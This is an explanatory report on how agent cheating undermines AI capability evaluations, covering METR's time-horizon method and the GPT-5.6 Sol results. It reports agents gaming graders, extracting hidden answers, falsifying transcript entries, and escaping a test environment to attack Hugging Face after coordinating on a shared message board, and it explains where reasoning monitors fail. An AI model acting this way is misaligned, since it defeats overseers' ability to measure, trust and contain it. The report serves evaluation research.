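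A monitor that read only the reasoning and caught all the cheating visible there would flag at most about 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs (60% of 12.6%) and 1.2% of Opus 4.7's (13% of 9.1%). Sol would seem to cheat about six times as often as Opus 4.7, when it actually cheated about 1.4 times as often. Such a monitor partly measures how much a model writes, so a developer could lower the apparent rate of cheating just by having the model write less.

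Reasoning that mentions cheating doesn't always mean the model cheated. In some runs the model considered whether an action would be cheating and decided against it, while in others it went ahead anyway. To tell these apart, the monitor needs a record of the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

### When agents left the test environment

Some of the most serious cases have involved tasks with no honest solution. AISI once accidentally made a task impossible by misconfiguring it, and the model kept trying to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but might have worked against less secure systems.

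A similar but much larger incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must capture a flag by exploiting a specified vulnerability. It wanted to estimate the most that its models could do, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The benchmark's makers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

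Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task.

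OpenAI (2026) first reported that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, which would make this attempted solution contamination. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, which is closer to grader gaming. The researchers relied on AI agents to classify the transcripts and did not have time to check the results carefully.

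Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the targets. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so submitting one would have earned a pass even on an impossible task. A high score would have been no evidence that the agents could exploit the specified vulnerabilities. They held back from submitting the flags because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. A low score might only have meant that tasks were impossible and the agents were busy with something else.

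The break-in was better evidence of dangerous capability than any score on that test could have been. OpenAI said the break-in implied that cyber capabilities seen in evaluations carry over to real systems. It doesn't show what one agent could do alone, because hundreds worked together, some of them for days. It also doesn't show what an ordinary user could get from a released model with its safeguards on.

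The investigation also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the recorded command or its output was not the real one. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the steps the agents took to set it up were still visible in the record. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler changes.

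## Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

A percentage score gives little idea of what an agent could do outside the test. METR instead converts an agent's results into a 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. For a leading model, the estimate depends on a small number of long tasks, so a few tasks passed by shortcut can change it a lot. For one model in June 2026, the estimate was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those passes.

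### From passes and failures to hours

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The version of the test that METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable human time, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those.

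Each agent typically attempts each task six to eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to individual tasks from large families of similar tasks.

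A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually much faster on the tasks they complete. The agent has about an even chance of success across tasks of that length, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also varies between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when agents had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

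### How a few long tasks move the result

Suppose an agent attempts tasks of only two lengths. It passes 80% of the one-hour tasks, all honestly. It also tries ten 16-hour tasks once each, solving two honestly, passing four by a shortcut and failing four. With only two lengths, the best-fitting curve goes exactly through both success rates, so we can find h and β by hand. The formula implies that the odds of success, meaning passes divided by failures, equal (h ÷ t)^β. If the four shortcut passes count as failures:

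- At one hour the odds are 80 ÷ 20, so h^β = 4.
- At 16 hours the odds are 2 ÷ 8, so (h ÷ 16)^β = 1/4.
- Dividing one equation by the other gives 16^β = 16, so β = 1 and h = 4 hours.

The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Shortcut passes count as | 16-hour tasks passed | Steepness (β) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 of 10 | 1.00 | 4 hours |
| Nothing (dropped) | 2 of 6 | 0.75 | 6.3 hours |
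| Successes | 6 of 10 | 0.35 | 50 hours |

If the agent had passed one more 16-hour task by a shortcut, counting all the shortcut passes as successes would give an estimate of about 1,250 hours, although the longest task in the example takes 16 hours.

Real estimates can move this way even without cheating. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set of tasks and just over 7 hours without the 34 public ones. Nearly all the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

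Very short tasks can also distort the curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. The horizon fell because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

METR's figures for how long tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in those figures, as large as the typical difference between people, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend across many models is therefore much more trustworthy than any one model's horizon.

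Multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI agents and found that difficulty hardly increased as the time humans took rose from 2 to 30 minutes. An agent could therefore need much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

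METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

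| Flagged attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (dropped) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR did not consider any of these results robust. It already regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks, so two of the three results are extrapolations from shorter work. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work.

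Cheating had mattered much less seven months earlier, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed that 14 were cheating. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, but didn't change METR's conclusions about risk. For Sol, the estimate was more than 20 times as long when flagged attempts counted as successes as when they counted as failures.

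### What each counting rule assumes

A model that cheats on a task could often have solved it honestly. In the cyber tests by Kouremetis and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4 cheated mostly on challenges that it could have solved without cheating. METR itself notes that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Counting a flagged attempt as a failure is therefore reasonable for measuring how often an agent delivers honest work under the instructions it was given, but much worse for estimating what the agent could do.

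Counting flagged attempts as successes treats finding the shortcut as the same skill as doing the task. Extracting hidden code takes skill, and an evaluator concerned about agents escaping from their test environment should measure it. But the time horizon relies on tasks getting harder for an agent as they get longer for a person. An exploit that reads the expected answer may be just as easy on a 20-hour task as on a one-hour task. The success rate then barely falls with task length, so the curve flattens and the horizon becomes very long. This happened in the worked example, where β fell from 1.00 to 0.35.

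Dropping the flagged attempts assumes that, without cheating, they would have gone about as well as the remaining attempts on tasks of similar length. If an agent turns to cheating when honest work is going badly, dropping those attempts removes mostly ones that would have failed, which makes the estimated horizon too long. If it cheats mainly because a shortcut is easy to see, the tasks affected may be no harder than the rest. Either way, the evaluator loses data, and in Sol's case several informative long tasks had no attempts left.

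There is good evidence that cheating is concentrated in certain tasks. In 2025, METR found cheating in 30.4% of o3's runs on RE-Bench but only 0.7% on HCAST, a much larger and more varied set of software tasks. METR suggested the rates differed because agents on RE-Bench could see the code that scored them. RE-Bench tasks are also long, and Opus 4.6's results show how much five of them can affect a horizon. An evaluator who dropped every flagged attempt by a model like o3 would lose a much larger share of attempts from RE-Bench than from HCAST, so the remaining attempts would not be typical of the full test.

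If the reviewers catch all the cheating, the length of task a model can complete without cheating should usually lie between the estimates from the first two rules, because the model would have passed some of the flagged tasks honestly and failed others. For Sol, the range is from 11 hours to more than 270, which is too wide to be very useful. Closing the shortcuts and running the tasks again, as Luo and colleagues did with three tasks, would provide evidence of which tasks the model can pass honestly, instead of relying on assumptions.

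### How METR reached a decision anyway

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds that determine which safeguards a model needs. Its highest threshold for AI self-improvement, Critical, applies to a model that could fully automate AI research and development. METR concluded that Sol was below that threshold, even though the measurement had failed.

METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models at software and research. Unearned passes could well have inflated some of those scores, as Luo and colleagues found on SWE-bench Pro. But if Sol isn't far ahead even with inflated scores, that supports METR's conclusion, unless competing models' scores are inflated more.

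The trend is weaker evidence because a time horizon test is partly meant to detect a model that breaks from it. Assuming that the trend holds therefore cannot fully replace the test. METR's conclusion is plausible mainly because the threshold is so high. The same evidence would be much less convincing if existing models were close to that threshold.

METR had been able to make a more detailed argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It confirmed that the model was roughly on trend, projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead using aggressive assumptions, and got a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. It then argued that agents with horizons below 20 hours were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold. A speed-up that large would require almost complete automation, because in at least some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing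 it. METR had also found that agents generally did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

Only one of the three estimates for Sol, 11.3 hours, is below 20 hours. The argument from 2025 would therefore have depended on a counting rule that METR had no strong reason to trust. The larger estimates would not have shown that Sol was dangerous, since 20 hours was a level METR considered low-risk, not a threshold for danger.

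METR's evaluation was also not fully independent. OpenAI had to approve the published summary and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR has since broadened its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful. An agent can't pass such a task by reading an answer file, though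 it might still learn to write bad proposals that impress a judge.

### Overstating and understating a danger

If an evaluation overstates a dangerous capability, as inflated WMDP-Bio scores can, a developer may delay a useful model or spend money on unnecessary safeguards. If it understates the capability, the developer may release a dangerous model without adequate protection.

Understating a model's capabilities matters more when a developer argues that the model is safe to release because it can't do something harmful. That argument depends on the model's failures, so the evaluator needs to know that they show a real inability. METR's usual rule counts flagged passes as failures. This is cautious when a developer wants to advertise its model's capabilities, but in a safety argument it can understate them, as the solve rate can in cyber tests.

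A sensible check is whether the safety conclusion holds under the counting rule least favourable to it. When METR counted all of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's successful cheating as legitimate and removed seven tasks that seemed broken, the model's horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR still considered this far from concerning, but Sol's horizon could not provide the same reassurance.

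An agent that took a shortcut may never have "tried" to do the task in Harding and Sharadin's sense, so the attempt is not a fair test of the capability. This is also true when the shortcut fails. An agent may spend its whole attempt looking for a published solution, as some did in the UK cyber tests, and run out of time for work it could have done.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task each time it tries honestly. Six honest attempts would all fail only 1.6% of the time, so six failures would be strong evidence that the agent can't do the task reliably. But if four of the six attempts were shortcuts, only two were honest, and both of those would fail 25% of the time. An evaluator who recorded all six as failures would be far too confident that the agent can't do the task reliably.

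Even six genuine failures may be weaker evidence than this suggests, because repeated attempts by the same agent tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of attempts at one task were all passes or all failures, when independent attempts would have given about 60%. An agent that fails six times may be repeating one mistake that a small hint would correct. Adding different tasks is therefore usually more informative than adding attempts at the same one.

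### What developers and regulators require

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for when a capability calls for more protection, but these are often much broader than any test. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for AI research in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. A model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, not to other inputs such as more computing power.

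No agent can meet this threshold by finding an answer file, because it concerns the pace of a whole company's research. But outsiders can hardly check whether a company has met it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently.

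Evaluators rely on agreements with developers to meet some of the conditions for a valid test. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked OpenAI to confirm that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR could not use test results alone to rule out these ways of understating a capability, and it did not independently verify OpenAI's assurances.

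METR also routinely reviews transcripts when it measures a time horizon. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several people check the flagged runs before changing any scores. The AI monitor used in the November 2025 evaluation had caught 95% of known cases of cheating by earlier models, but it might do worse with a newer model that cheats in less familiar ways.

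Developers sometimes disclose cheating and related behaviour in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, without correcting scores for it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI wrote in Sol's system card that it had replayed real coding tasks from its employees. In about one in 400, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as inventing research results or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. This is useful evidence of how the model behaves at work, but readers can't use it to decide which benchmark passes to discount.

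The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more explicit about validity. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, so an unearned pass violates it. External validity means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

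Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which can include agents' transcripts. The AI Office can ask for more. Five would probably be enough to expose cheating as frequent as Luo and colleagues found on SWE-bench Pro, where about two-thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes were violations. If two-thirds of all runs were violations, five random transcripts would all be clean less than 1% of the time. But METR confirmed cheating in only about 4% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs. At that rate, all five would be clean more than 80% of the time, even though the cheating changed the model's estimated horizon by about an hour.
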